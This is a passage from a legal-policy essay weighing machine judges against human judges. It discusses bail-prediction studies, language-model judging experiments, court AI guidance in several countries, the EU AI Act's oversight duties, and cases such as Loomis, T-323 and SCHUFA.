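4. So where a machine suits the task, people should consider asking for a well-calibrated machine decision.

Huq's claim is narrower than Volokh's because it is limited to tasks that suit a machine. He has in mind decisions that officials make in large numbers and for which they have plenty of past data, such as welfare determinations and the predictions used in bail and sentencing. He thinks machines are unsuited to decisions with a moral element, which include much of what courts now decide at trial.

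Huq points out that American due process doctrine requires a procedure to keep errors acceptably low across all cases, but does not guarantee each person a correct result. He thinks the available evidence often favours machines for prediction tasks. He gives the example of Flint, Michigan, which in 2018 gave up a highly effective machine-learning tool for locating defective water pipes under pressure from the community. The city went back to having people choose where to look, and they found defective pipes far less often.

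The demand for individual consideration is harder to dismiss. Huq borrows an example from the philosopher Martin Smith, in which a laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, can reasonably bet that the screen is blue, while a friend who walks past can see that it is. If the screen had been another colour, the friend's belief would have been different but the owner's would have been the same. A court that punished people on statistics alone would be in the owner's position, because its verdict would not depend on what the defendant did. The verdict would therefore give him no reason to obey the law.

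Huq accepts that this weakens deterrence, but says that deterrence is the state's interest, not the defendant's, and that governments mostly use machine learning for predictions anyway. The first point is not very convincing, because a man convicted for resembling past offenders surely has a complaint of his own, that nothing he did could have kept him out of prison. The second is better, since a human judge who predicts that a defendant will abscond also relies on how similar people have behaved.

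The most troubling case for Huq, which he retells from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, is that of Catherine Taylor of Arkansas. She was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and she got the mistake corrected only when one conscientious person looked into it. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, a restatement of Huq's position for general readers, explains why he would still not give everyone an individual appeal. If wealthy parents are the main people who contest their children's grades, flawed human reviewers may raise grades that were rightly low and so increase the total number of errors. Huq would rather have someone review the tool's overall performance. Such a review might well have shown how often the background check flagged the wrong people, but it would probably have come too late to help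 Taylor get housing.

It is also unclear what "well-calibrated" means. Huq, who calls his proposal tentative, applies the term to a tool that doesn't rely on flawed training data and otherwise meets common industry standards. Statisticians use it more narrowly. They call a risk score calibrated if, among people given a 10% risk, about 10% go on to offend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that very few validation studies of risk scores report calibration in this narrower sense, so at present a defendant who claimed a right to a well-calibrated decision would often have no figures to rely on.

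Nor does calibration settle who bears the errors. In this invented example, a tool rates 100 people in each of two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 60, of whom 30 reoffend | 20, of whom 10 reoffend |
| Rated low risk | 40, of whom 4 reoffend | 80, of whom 8 reoffend |
| People who do not reoffend | 66 | 82 |
| Of these, rated high risk | 30 (45%) | 10 (12%) |

In both groups, people rated high have a 50% chance of reoffending and people rated low have a 10% chance, so the tool is calibrated. But people who would not have reoffended are nearly four times as likely to be rated high in group A as in the other group. Except in unusual circumstances, no tool can be calibrated and also equalise this error rate when the groups reoffend at different rates. Huq answers that human judges face the same problem and make more errors overall. The Regulatory Review's *A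 Right to a Better Decision* (2024) takes his conclusion to be a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. On that reading, the dispute depends on evidence about who decides better.

### People who get no decision at all

A court that is too slow or expensive to use also produces wrong results, because some valid claims never reach a judge. Volokh suspects that much public hostility to the legal system comes from its cost and delay, and that machine judges would win people over by being cheap and fast.

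This access argument can justify using a machine that is less accurate than a judge. Suppose 1,000 workers have valid claims for unpaid wages, but court fees and a year's wait put off 400 of them. Judges wrongly reject 12% of the other 600 claims, so 528 workers are paid. A machine that errs in 15% of cases, but is cheap and quick enough for all 1,000 to use, gets 850 of them paid. But cheap courts also attract bad claims. If 2,000 people also file groundless claims, a machine with the same error rate makes 300 employers pay money they don't owe. The argument therefore works best for claims that are easy to check. Huq similarly argues that the state tends to use a power more when each use costs less. A private debt collector who files in bulk would presumably do the same.

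Automated decisions would hardly shrink some backlogs. In late 2025 nearly 80,000 cases were waiting in the Crown Court, which tries serious crime in England and Wales, but those trials need jurors, barristers and courtrooms more than written judgments. Small civil disputes that a court can decide from documents alone are a more natural place to start.

Sir Geoffrey Vos, the outgoing head of civil justice in England and Wales, has said that the public is likely to accept AI-made decisions in time, as Legal Cheek reported in October 2026. In a 2023 speech he said he expected this fairly soon for commercial and compensation disputes, but doubted that people would ever accept it for the welfare of children. He also wanted litigants always to be able to appeal to a human judge. Volokh offers in vitro fertilisation as a precedent. In a 1969 American poll 62% of people disapproved of it and 26%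 approved, but by 1978, the year of the first such birth, 60% approved and 28% disapproved. Opinion of machine judges may likewise change around the time they are shown to work. That would not prove that people should accept them, since people can also get used to a bad court.

### How consistent human judges are

If a machine only has to decide as well as the average judge, the standard may not be very high. Controlled experiments reviewed by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi have found that professional judges are prone to confirmation bias, hindsight bias and anchoring, among other errors. In the best-known anchoring experiment, which Birte Englich and colleagues published in 2006, German lawyers rolled a pair of loaded dice before sentencing a fictional shoplifter. Those who rolled a nine gave sentences of about eight months on average, and those who rolled a three gave about five.

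These were paper cases, and a judge may be more careful with a real defendant. Evidence from real courts comes from systems that assign cases at random. Each judge there gets roughly the same mix of cases over time, so large differences in outcome must come from the judges. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales and colleagues found that Colombian asylum seekers in Miami had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another in the same building. Other researchers have found that judges are slightly less likely to grant a case if they granted the one before, as if a run of similar decisions had to end. This is the gambler's fallacy, since the previous case has no bearing on the merits of the next.

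Judges' accounts of their own reasoning are not always reliable either. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research on American trademark cases in which courts said they weighed as many as thirteen factors, but only two appeared to affect the result. In an older study of bail, judges said they considered a wide range of facts but seemed to follow the prosecutor's recommendation almost exclusively.

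Judges can differ without either being mistaken. A strict bail judge jails more people who would have come back to court, while a lenient one releases more who will not. The two may agree about every defendant's risk and disagree only about which error is worse. Even so, whether a defendant is jailed can depend on which judge hears the case. A single program would remove that element of chance by applying the same degree of strictness to everyone, but somebody would have to choose how strict it should be.

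### What the New York bail study simulated

The most influential comparison of judges with a machine is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used records of bail decisions in New York City. They trained a program to predict from a defendant's record whether he would commit what they called crime, mainly failing to appear in court. Then they asked what would have happened if the program had chosen whom to release.

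Comparing a machine's decisions with judges' decisions is hard because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. Released defendants with similar records may be a poor guide, because judges see things that the records leave out. For example, a judge may have jailed only one of two men with identical files because that man threatened a witness in the corridor.

Kleinberg and colleagues avoided much of this problem by using the random assignment of cases to judges who differed in leniency. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, of whom 18 miss court. A stricter judge, with a comparable 100, releases 80, of whom 15 miss court. The program can start from the lenient judge's 90 and pick ten more to jail. If six of those ten had missed court, then 12 of the remaining 80 did, compared with 15 of the strict judge's 80. Every outcome in this comparison is known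 because the lenient judge released all 90.

The method can't cover the ten defendants whom even the lenient judge jailed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that, for people like them, the researchers ran the simulation under several assumptions about what the judges might have seen. The researchers also had to consider that a judge may jail someone for reasons other than risk. Bail suited their purpose because, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the law required these judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest.

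The study's two main figures describe alternative policies. If the program jailed as many people as the judges did, but chose those it rated riskiest, crime would fall by up to 24.7%. If it instead released more people until crime reached the level under the judges, the number jailed would fall by up to 41.9%. A city could have either gain in full or some of each. Both figures are simulated, since no court released anyone on the program's advice, and they depend partly on the assumptions about jailed defendants.

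The findings about the judges may matter more than the headline figures. The additional people whom strict judges jailed came from all levels of risk, not just from the riskiest of those whom lenient judges would release. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people accused of minor offenses and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. A program trained only to imitate the judges did better than they did. It had learned their general habits without the variation from one case to the next, which suggests that much of their error came from inconsistency.

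Later work supports a more selective use of machines. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the same data under weaker assumptions and estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic errors in predicting misconduct. Replacing human decisions where those errors occurred was a clear improvement, but replacing all human decisions was an improvement only on some views of how bad it is to jail people unnecessarily. The program in these studies was also more sophisticated than most instruments that courts use. In the Dane County trial, the PSA's recommendations contained more errors than judges' unaided decisions and would have led to cash bail too often, so the case for letting machines decide where they do better does not extend to the PSA there.

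### Language models as judges

Predicting a missed court date is a small part of judging. To test other parts of it, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave language models cases that other researchers had earlier put to American federal judges. In their first experiment (2025), GPT-4o decided an appeal in a simulated war-crimes case. The researchers varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether precedent supported the decision under appeal. Sympathy for the defendant had influenced the 31 judges, but precedent had made little difference. GPT-4o's decisions followed precedent and were unaffected by sympathy, much like those of law students. Prompts designed to make it decide more like the judges mostly failed.

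In a second experiment (2026), Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 a car-accident case that depended on which state's law applied. It reached the legally correct result every time, compared with 52% for 61 federal judges. This will impress people who want judges to apply the law as written, but those who think experienced judges know when applying a rule would be unjust may suspect that the machine, like the students, has not learned this yet. The experiments can't settle that disagreement, but they undercut the assumption that human judges are especially good at following the law.

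Writing a judgment from scratch was harder for the models of 2025. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a Polish model, on the examination that selects members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. All three did acceptably on 50 multiple-choice questions about the law, but none passed the written part, in which candidates have two hours to analyse a case. The models cited provisions wrongly, invented material and argued weakly. This is close to the comparison Volokh asks for, since members of the chamber have to do well in the same examination.

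Karp and colleagues also had language models mark the answers, and the models' marks often diverged from those of the official committee. That is a problem for Volokh's design, in which the program writes several draft opinions and has to select the one that would best persuade an expert, because extra drafts don't help if the program can't distinguish a good opinion from a bad one.

A good judge should respond to arguments without letting the better advocate win every time. Suttle and Lillis (2026) devised a way to measure this in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, using 15 appeals on which human judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Language models of varying ability argued each side, and other models decided the cases. If a model's decision changes when a weaker advocate argues the same side of the same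 case, the advocate's skill is affecting the result.

The cases had no agreed right answer, so the method can measure how easily a model is swayed but not whether it was swayed correctly. Suttle and Lillis found that models behave differently when they hear two opposing advocates than when a single party tries to persuade them. Experiments in which one person argues with a chatbot may therefore be of little use in predicting how it would behave in court. Suttle and Lillis also cite earlier research in which larger models, and models that reason at length before answering, were harder to persuade.

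The outcome of a case can depend on which judge hears it, and language models may not even remove this element of chance. Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme put 500 hard legal questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5, and found that the models sometimes changed their answer when asked the same question again, even on settings meant to prevent this. Running the program several times and taking the majority answer would help, though the result would still be close to chance when the answers split six to four.

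Newer models have since replaced all those named here, including GPT-5, so the failure in the Polish examination and the unstable answers are weak evidence about what current models can do. They are better evidence that a court should test the particular model it plans to use on the intended task, since a model that passes a multiple-choice test may still be unable to write a judgment.

### Machine decisions on offer

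Volokh expected machine judging to start in arbitration, where the parties choose their own decision-maker and businesses often care more about time and money than about having a human decide. He suggested that a consumer group and a business group could agree on a set of test cases and acceptable results, then approve a program that produced those results.

In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a large private provider, introduced what it calls an AI arbitrator for construction disputes decided on documents alone. Both parties must agree to use it. The system analyses the claims and evidence and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, changes if necessary and issues. Despite its name, the system assists a human arbitrator, and how much the human review adds depends on how often the arbitrator would notice a bad draft.

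Public courts have been more cautious. The press reported in 2019 that Estonia was building a robot judge for small claims, but its justice ministry later denied it. In England and Wales, Sir Colin Birss, who is to succeed Vos, has issued a position statement that bars AI tools from determining the outcome of a case. According to Legal Cheek, a judge must review and approve every AI output used in judicial work. Vos may be right about what the public will accept in time, but the courts he is leaving do not plan to let AI decide cases soon.

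### Who can say that the machine is right?

Researchers can check bail decisions by counting missed court dates. In other areas, some scholars think the law is too indeterminate for anyone to show that a machine is more accurate than a judge. *Accuracy and the Robot Judge* replies that this could be shown by consensus, by comparison or by process. To use consensus, for example, a court could collect cases on which nearly all experienced lawyers agree, and count how often human judges and the machine each depart from the agreed answer.

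In the remaining cases, good lawyers disagree about the answer. A defender of machines can argue that if experts divide evenly, nobody can show that the machine's answer is worse than the judge's, so the court may as well use the machine, which is cheaper and more consistent. But the democratic argument for human judges is strongest where the law leaves the answer open, and Huq's exclusion of decisions with a moral element would also rule out machines in many of these cases.

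Ebrahimi Afrouzi's objection in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024) would apply even to a machine that perfectly predicted a good judge's decisions. Its output would come from correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts, rather than from the kind of reasons a valid decision needs. Volokh anticipates this objection with two imaginary machines. Judge Hal applies programmed rules of law, while Judge Robby generates millions of opinions and screens them against precedent. If experts find that Robby's opinions fit the law better, Volokh would appoint Robby. They disagree about whether good reasons are part of what makes a decision valid or only a sign that it is likely to be right. If they are part of it, no test of a machine's output can answer Ebrahimi Afrouzi's objection.

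Correlations should worry even someone who cares only about results. A program may do well on ordinary test cases by relying on something that usually accompanies a good argument, and then fail on the first case where one appears without the other. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, warn more generally against inferring from the deep flaws in human decisions that machines will do better. They are right that the Miami asylum figures are not evidence for any particular program. Their warning defeats many less careful arguments for automation, but not Volokh's, because he requires the program to be compared with human judges and to do at least as well.

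### The same error in every case

Volokh regards hacking and hidden faults as the most serious practical problems. Corrupting a judge affects only that judge's cases, but a single program might decide every case in a state, so attackers would gain far more by hacking it. The program might also have learned to favour words that happened to appear in winning briefs. Human judges have weaknesses that lawyers exploit, but it is hard to imagine a phrase that would make all of them rule for the same side.

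Concentration also changes who suffers from ordinary mistakes. The tool in the invented court office was wrong in 80 of 1,000 files. If those files have nothing in common, the errors fall more or less at random. But if they all involve tenants with unwritten leases, every such tenant loses, and appealing to the same program is useless. With human judges, some of those tenants would probably have found one who understood the point. The overall accuracy rate would be the same in both cases.

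An engineer who finds the fault can correct it everywhere at once, and the court can search its records for everyone affected, neither of which is possible with a bias shared by a thousand judges. The tenants still need someone to notice the pattern, and Volokh thinks publishing the program would help, because advocacy groups could then run their own tests. Publication would also help rich litigants, who could try thousands of versions of their argument until they found one that triggered a fault.

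Courts could use several programs built in different ways, so that no single fault or hack affected every case. But a litigant's result would then depend partly on which program was assigned to her case, and machine judges were supposed to remove that kind of chance.

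## The case for machines that assist and a human who decides

If the program that misjudges unwritten leases only gives advice, each tenant still has a judge who may notice the mistake. Most courts and legislators have settled on this arrangement, in which judges may use software but a person has to make the decision. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Tools can save judges time and make their decisions more accurate and consistent.
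2. A judge who sees a tool's answer can correct it from what she knows about the case.
3. Litigants can ask a judge for reasons, appeal against her decision and complain about her conduct. These procedures assume that a person holds the office.
4. So courts should take advice from machines and leave the decision with the judge.

The first two steps suggest that a judge with a tool could do better than either one alone. In the invented court office, a reviewer who accepted the tool's answer exactly when it was right would make errors only in the 20 files that both got wrong. Nobody uses advice that well, but the reviewer in the example still made fewer errors with the tool than either would have made alone.

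The time saved is easier to see. Legal Cheek's *AI is helping litigants in person draft better submissions* (2026) quotes Baroness Carr, the Lady Chief Justice of England and Wales, who told peers that she wanted "AI doing the laundry so that judges can do the art". The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours light regulation, reports that 68% of state courts had staff shortages in the past year and points out that delays keep people in jail before trial.

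Consistency is harder to reconcile with leaving the decision to a human. A shared risk score might bring the decisions of a strict judge and a lenient one closer together, but only to the extent that they follow it. If each judge departs from the score whenever her own view differs, the outcome still depends on which judge hears the case.

Appeals and discipline may not correct a judge's over-reliance on AI. An appeal court reviews the judge's written reasons, but if a model wrote them, they may read well even though nobody weighed the evidence. R Street notes that judges also face few formal consequences for errors that AI introduces into their rulings.

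Still, the arrangement has a practical attraction. People who disagree about whether a machine could ever be a proper judge can agree to let it prepare a chronology, and a court that dislikes the results can stop using the tool, provided its judges can still do the work. Lord Sales, deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, doubts that they always will. According to the Bulgarian article *AI искове, AI съдия*, he warned that judges who stop researching, analysing and writing will lose their critical abilities, and that the human in the loop may gradually become a rubber stamp. (He would nevertheless consider automated decisions in low-value civil disputes, especially where the parties agree.)

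Supporters of assisted judging also disagree about which tools count as assistance. Sir Brian Leveson, a retired English judge, recommended AI for summaries, transcription and translation in his review of the criminal courts, according to Legal Cheek's *Use AI to help tackle huge court backlog, says top retired judge* (2026). But he warned against tools that forecast outcomes, because he thought the potential for bias was too great. His approach would largely exclude the risk scores that American judges have received as advice for years.

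### Rules against delegating the decision

Many rules forbid judges to delegate the decision and leave them to work out what that means.

| Rule | Status | What the human must do |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion of China's Supreme People's Court on AI in the courts (2022) | Applies to courts throughout China | Decide the case, however far technology develops, and treat AI results only as a reference |
| Interim guidance of the US federal judiciary (2025) | Advice, which individual courts can develop into policies | Avoid delegating core judicial functions such as deciding cases, and verify AI output |
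| California Rules of Court, rule 10.430 (2025) | Binds courts that allow generative AI | Take reasonable steps to verify output and correct errors |
| UNESCO guidelines for courts and tribunals (2025) | Not binding | Keep AI systems under human oversight |
| Draft regulations from the Indian Supreme Court's AI Committee (2026) | Draft, released in June 2026 | Leave decisions to the judge, though AI may supplement research |

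China's opinion is the most categorical, and it makes whoever decides the case responsible for the result. But it also encourages courts to use software that warns when a ruling differs from rulings in similar cases, which gives judges a reason to conform even though the decision is formally theirs.

The American federal guidance of July 2025 lets judges and their staff experiment with AI and holds them accountable for work they do with its help. Robert Conrad, who directs the federal courts' administrative office, described the guidance in a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee that October. A judge can comply by verifying an AI draft or, if she thinks writing reasons is a core judicial function, by not asking for one.

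California's rule covers court staff, but covers judges only in tasks outside their adjudicative role. For judges deciding cases, a separate standard (10.80) recommends similar precautions but does not require them.

The version of SB 574 that the California Senate passed in January 2026 concerns lawyers and arbitrators, although the R Street Institute describes the bill as barring judges from delegating decisions to AI. That version would forbid an arbitrator to delegate any part of the decision-making process to generative AI. "Any part" is broad enough that it might cover the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator, even though a human reviews its drafts.

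ETV Bharat's *AI May Support Judicial Process, But Can Never Replace Judges* (2026) reports a speech in which Chief Justice Surya Kant explained that India's draft rests on a principle of human primacy. The High Court of Kerala had already adopted a stricter policy for its district courts in 2025, telling judges not to use AI tools to reach any finding, order or judgment. This seems to rule out asking a model who should win, even if the judge later disagrees with its answer.

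The Philippine Supreme Court included "human-centered augmented intelligence" in the name of its framework to stress that technology supports human intelligence. Justice Marvic Leonen, who chairs the responsible committee, said that AI would never make a decision in court, according to the Daily Tribune's *Leonen warns against blind reliance on AI in legal practice* (2026). South Africa's judiciary was still finalising its policy in October 2026. ITWeb's *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready* reports that in the South African case *FJL v TGO*, Judge Ingrid Opperman distinguished AI as an assistant from AI as "a decision-maker or verifier of last instance". In her view, a judge could not fulfil the duty to check one model's work by asking another model to check it.

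Some guidance varies the human's role with the risk. R Street reproduces a scheme from the National Center for State Courts, which advises American state courts. The scheme classes drafting opinions as moderate risk and requires a human to actively verify the draft's accuracy. It classes pretrial risk assessments and sentencing recommendations as high risk, which calls for human review and a human final decision. It classes automated decisions about prison or family relations as unacceptable. The moderate rating for draft opinions is odd, because a draft usually contains an outcome as well as reasons for it, so a judge who asks for a draft also receives a recommendation.

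### The position statement for England and Wales

On 9 October 2026 the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary of England and Wales published a more detailed policy, the *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. It allows AI, subject to strict safeguards and testing, to support judicial decision-making but not to replace it. According to Scottish Legal News' *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI*, the policy bans tools that determine the outcome of a case or displace a judge's reasoning, assessment of the evidence or exercise of discretion.

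The judge responsible for a piece of work must review, verify and approve every AI output used in it, and remains fully accountable, as Rose (2026) reports in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*. The judge may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the United Kingdom, provide enterprise-level data protection and have web access disabled.

A central steering group, chaired by the lead judge for AI, oversees the tools. Sir Colin Birss held that post when he issued the statement. The group examines legal, ethical, operational, security and data protection issues before any new product or use can go ahead, and people can bring concerns to it afterwards. It is "the sole route for oversight" of developing, piloting and deploying AI tools, according to the statement as quoted by Legal Cheek. Putting a judge in charge partly addresses the worry about tools that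 a ministry controls.

The judiciary has so far concentrated on lower-risk uses. Its pilots covered tasks such as summaries, transcription, redaction, chronologies and document analysis, and tested how much human checking the outputs needed.

The position statement guides senior judges and officials on how to adopt AI. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2025) gives individual judges more practical instructions. Under this guidance, judges are personally responsible for what they produce in their own name and must always read the underlying documents. Reading the documents protects against a summary that leaves something out, but it also limits how much work the summary can save. A judge with a 600-page file can use a summary to find her way around it, but she must still read the whole file.

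The guidance recommends against using AI for legal analysis because current public chatbots do not produce convincing reasoning. It also discourages using it for research that a judge cannot verify independently. These reasons may not apply to a better model or an approved private tool. Scottish Legal News' *England: Judges to test AI assistants in bid to speed up Crown Court cases* describes the government's plan to test more ambitious assistants, which would analyse case material and carry out legal research for judges.

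In 2023 Birss used ChatGPT to write part of a judgment, explaining that he already knew the answer and could recognise an acceptable one. His explanation suggests a sensible standard, and a judge who follows it uses the tool to save typing. It is less helpful for a long draft on an unfamiliar point, where she may recognise fluent prose more easily than correct law.

### What the EU AI Act asks of people who oversee AI

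The European Union's AI Act mostly regulates products, so its main requirements apply to suppliers. Point 8(a) of Annex III classifies AI systems as "high-risk" if they are intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a concrete set of facts. Courts may still use these systems, but suppliers must meet requirements including data quality, documentation and human oversight.

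According to Recital 61 of the EU AI Act, AI may support judges, but "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals explain the purpose of an EU law and guide its interpretation, but they do not create duties of their own. The Act's binding articles do not define a human-driven decision or set a minimum amount of work that the human must do.

The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples that show where assistance becomes high-risk:

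| What the system does | How the Commission treats it |
|---|---|
| Drafts a judgment from the facts and submissions | High-risk |
| Selects precedents for the facts of a case and suggests how they apply | High-risk |
| Improves the style of a judgment that a judge has drafted | Exempt |
| Compares a judge's draft with the file and lists factual questions it has missed | Exempt, if it does not suggest the answers |
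| Builds a chronology without evaluating the evidence | Outside the category |

A tool that helps after the judge has written her decision is usually exempt because it improves work a human has already completed, but a tool that drafts the decision first is not exempt, even in small claims. The Commission also considers connected functions together, so a supplier cannot avoid regulation by splitting a drafting system into modules that look harmless.

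The Commission's treatment of chronologies is less convincing. It excludes timeline tools because they organise facts without drawing conclusions, but deciding which events to include can require some judgement, and a judge who reads a timeline before she knows the case well may not notice that it omits an event.

Article 14 sets out what the human overseer must be able to do. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, suppliers must provide a high-risk system in a way that enables the overseer, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

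- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output in any particular situation;
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

These are mostly things the overseer must be able to do, so a judge who understands the system, knows about automation bias and can reject the system's draft meets the description even if she never rejects one. Knowing about automation bias may not help much on its own. In Skitka's flight simulator, a displayed reminder to verify made no difference, although training about the two kinds of error reduced commission errors.

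In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue that the duty to enable awareness of automation bias is hard to enforce, and that the Act's focus on suppliers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a supplier can put a warning in the manual, but the court controls how many cases a judge must finish and how quickly.

The Act requires more checking for one technology, systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. It has no similar rule for draft judgments. One explanation is that courts already have appeals, though an appeal comes after the judgment and costs money.

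These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July 2026, moved the date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Older systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, under the amended transitional rules reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

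### When advice becomes the decision

Courts have had to consider how much a tool can influence a judge before the judge is no longer the one deciding. The best-known American case is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Prosecutors had linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting, and he pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool, rated him a high risk. The judge mentioned the risk tools when he ruled out probation, and he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis argued that using the score violated due process because the tool's maker kept its method secret and because the score described groups rather than him.

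The Wisconsin court upheld the sentence but limited the use of COMPAS. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. She may consider it when assessing whether an offender could live safely under supervision, but it may not determine her answer, and she must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports containing a score must also carry warnings about its limits, including that it relies on group data and that some studies have questioned whether it rates minority offenders as higher risk than it should.

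When a judge must give reasons independent of the score, an appeal court can review them. But a judge who has seen a high score may find the defendant's record more alarming than she otherwise would, and then cite the record as an independent reason. In Loomis's case, the sentencing judge later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the higher court accepted this. He may well have been right, but people are bad at judging what influenced them.

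Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote in a concurring opinion that judges could consider COMPAS but not rely on it. The distinction is difficult to apply, because a judge who gives a different sentence because of the score has relied on it, and there is little point in supplying a score that can never change the sentence.

Colombia's Constitutional Court put more weight on timing. Its judgment T-323 of 2024 concerned an autistic child whose family wanted his health insurer to waive payments for his treatment. An appeal judge in Cartagena ruled for the child in 2023, and his ruling included several legal questions he had asked ChatGPT and its answers. The Constitutional Court found that AI had not replaced the judge and that he had not breached due process, because he had reached his decision and the reasons for it before he turned to ChatGPT.

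The court also set principles for future cases, under which judges must make clear when and how they used AI, check its output and not let it replace human reasoning. It ordered the body that administers the judiciary to issue guidelines, which came out in December 2024. Its approach is stricter than *Loomis* in one respect, because the court considers whether the judge had already done the reasoning before using AI, whereas a Wisconsin judge can see the score first and reason afterwards.

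Under European data protection law, it matters how strongly an automated output influences a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation might try to avoid this rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends.

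The Court of Justice of the European Union made that harder in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated her score. The agency argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise there would be a gap in protection, because the agency, which understood the score, would say it had decided nothing, and the lender would often be unable to explain the score.

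The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal, so the Court of Justice did not need to say how strongly a score must influence the decision. But a high rate of agreement between scores and decisions does not prove strong influence, since a lender's staff may have studied each file and found that the score was nearly always right.

The judgment concerned a lender, and applying it to courts would take further argument. Criminal courts in the EU come under a separate directive with its own restriction on solely automated decisions. But the judgment's reasoning fits risk scores fairly well. If judges detained almost everyone whom a tool rated high, a defendant could argue that the tool had made the decision before the hearing.

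### Two edits and a signature

Suppose a judge in a tenancy dispute uploads the filings and evidence to a language model and asks for a draft ruling. The draft finds for the landlord. She corrects a date, softens a remark about the tenant and signs. The parties see only the ruling, but whether she has decided the case depends on her jurisdiction and on facts that do not appear in it.

In England and Wales, the judge is accountable for every word, and she must have used an approved tool, read the documents herself and verified the draft. If she did so, making only two changes is not a breach, since a good draft needs few. But the tool must not have displaced her reasoning, and the model wrote all the reasoning in the draft. She might say that she read it critically and agreed with it, but the word "displace" does not settle whether agreeing with the model's reasons is enough or whether she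 had to work out her own first. The tenant would struggle to raise the point, because the 2025 guidance does not generally require judges to disclose preparatory work.

The EU AI Act is clearer about the software than about the judge. A system sold for drafting judgments is high-risk, so from December 2027 it will have to meet the requirements for human oversight. If she used a general chatbot instead, its supplier may never have intended it for courts, and the Act can treat whoever repurposes it for high-risk use as the supplier. Neither classification determines whether she decided the case. She could reject the draft, as Article 14 is meant to ensure. Recital 61 requires the final decision to be human-driven, and one could argue that hers was because she requested, corrected and signed the ruling, or equally that it wasn't because she only intervened at the end to check the date.

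Colombia's T-323 gives the clearest result. If she asked for the draft before she had worked through the case, the model supplied the reasoning that the court reserves for judges, and later edits would not obviously cure that. Her silence about the model would also breach the duty of transparency. The hard case is a judge who had privately concluded that the landlord should win but had written nothing down. She had reached an outcome but perhaps not the reasons for it, and judges sometimes change their minds when they find they cannot write an opinion that justifies the outcome. The Cartagena judge was in a better position because the court could see his own reasoning in the ruling.

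A recent English case, *Cornwall Council v M and F*, suggests how a court might approach authorship. An independent social worker had used AI to generate an entire expert report from her notes, and maintained that the conclusions were hers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court Gives Little Weight To Expert Evidence* (2026) reports that the Family Court saw a sliding scale between help with presentation and authorship by AI. The court was concerned that her report had strayed into AI authorship, and gave her evidence little weight, partly for that reason and partly because it lacked rigour. The judge in the tenancy case contributed even less than the social worker, since the model worked from the parties' documents and she gave it no notes of her own.

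The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, has since distinguished more precisely between kinds of AI use. Its final report on AI in court documents separates AI that generates the substance of a document from AI that influences it, for instance by affecting which facts the document emphasises. The Society for Computers & Law's *CJC issues final report on using AI to prepare court documents* explains that the council wants witnesses of fact to declare that AI has neither generated nor influenced the substance of their statements. Judges' use of AI was outside the council's remit, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Court* (2026). Under the proposal, a judge would not generally have to say whether AI had written a ruling, even in a case where witnesses had to make this declaration.

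## The case that human review is a weak safeguard

If a judge signs a machine's draft after two small edits, a human has reviewed it, but the review protects the tenant only if the judge would have noticed a serious mistake. Several scholars accept that somebody should catch a machine's errors but doubt that requiring human review achieves this. They object that legislators have given reviewers this job without finding out whether people can do it. Unlike Volokh, they don't conclude that a good enough machine should decide alone.

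### Green's argument

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, makes the fullest case that human review is a weak safeguard. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveys 41 policies. Some forbid decisions made solely by a machine, some stress that officials may depart from its advice, and some demand that human involvement be meaningful. Each approach works only if the official can tell when the machine is wrong.

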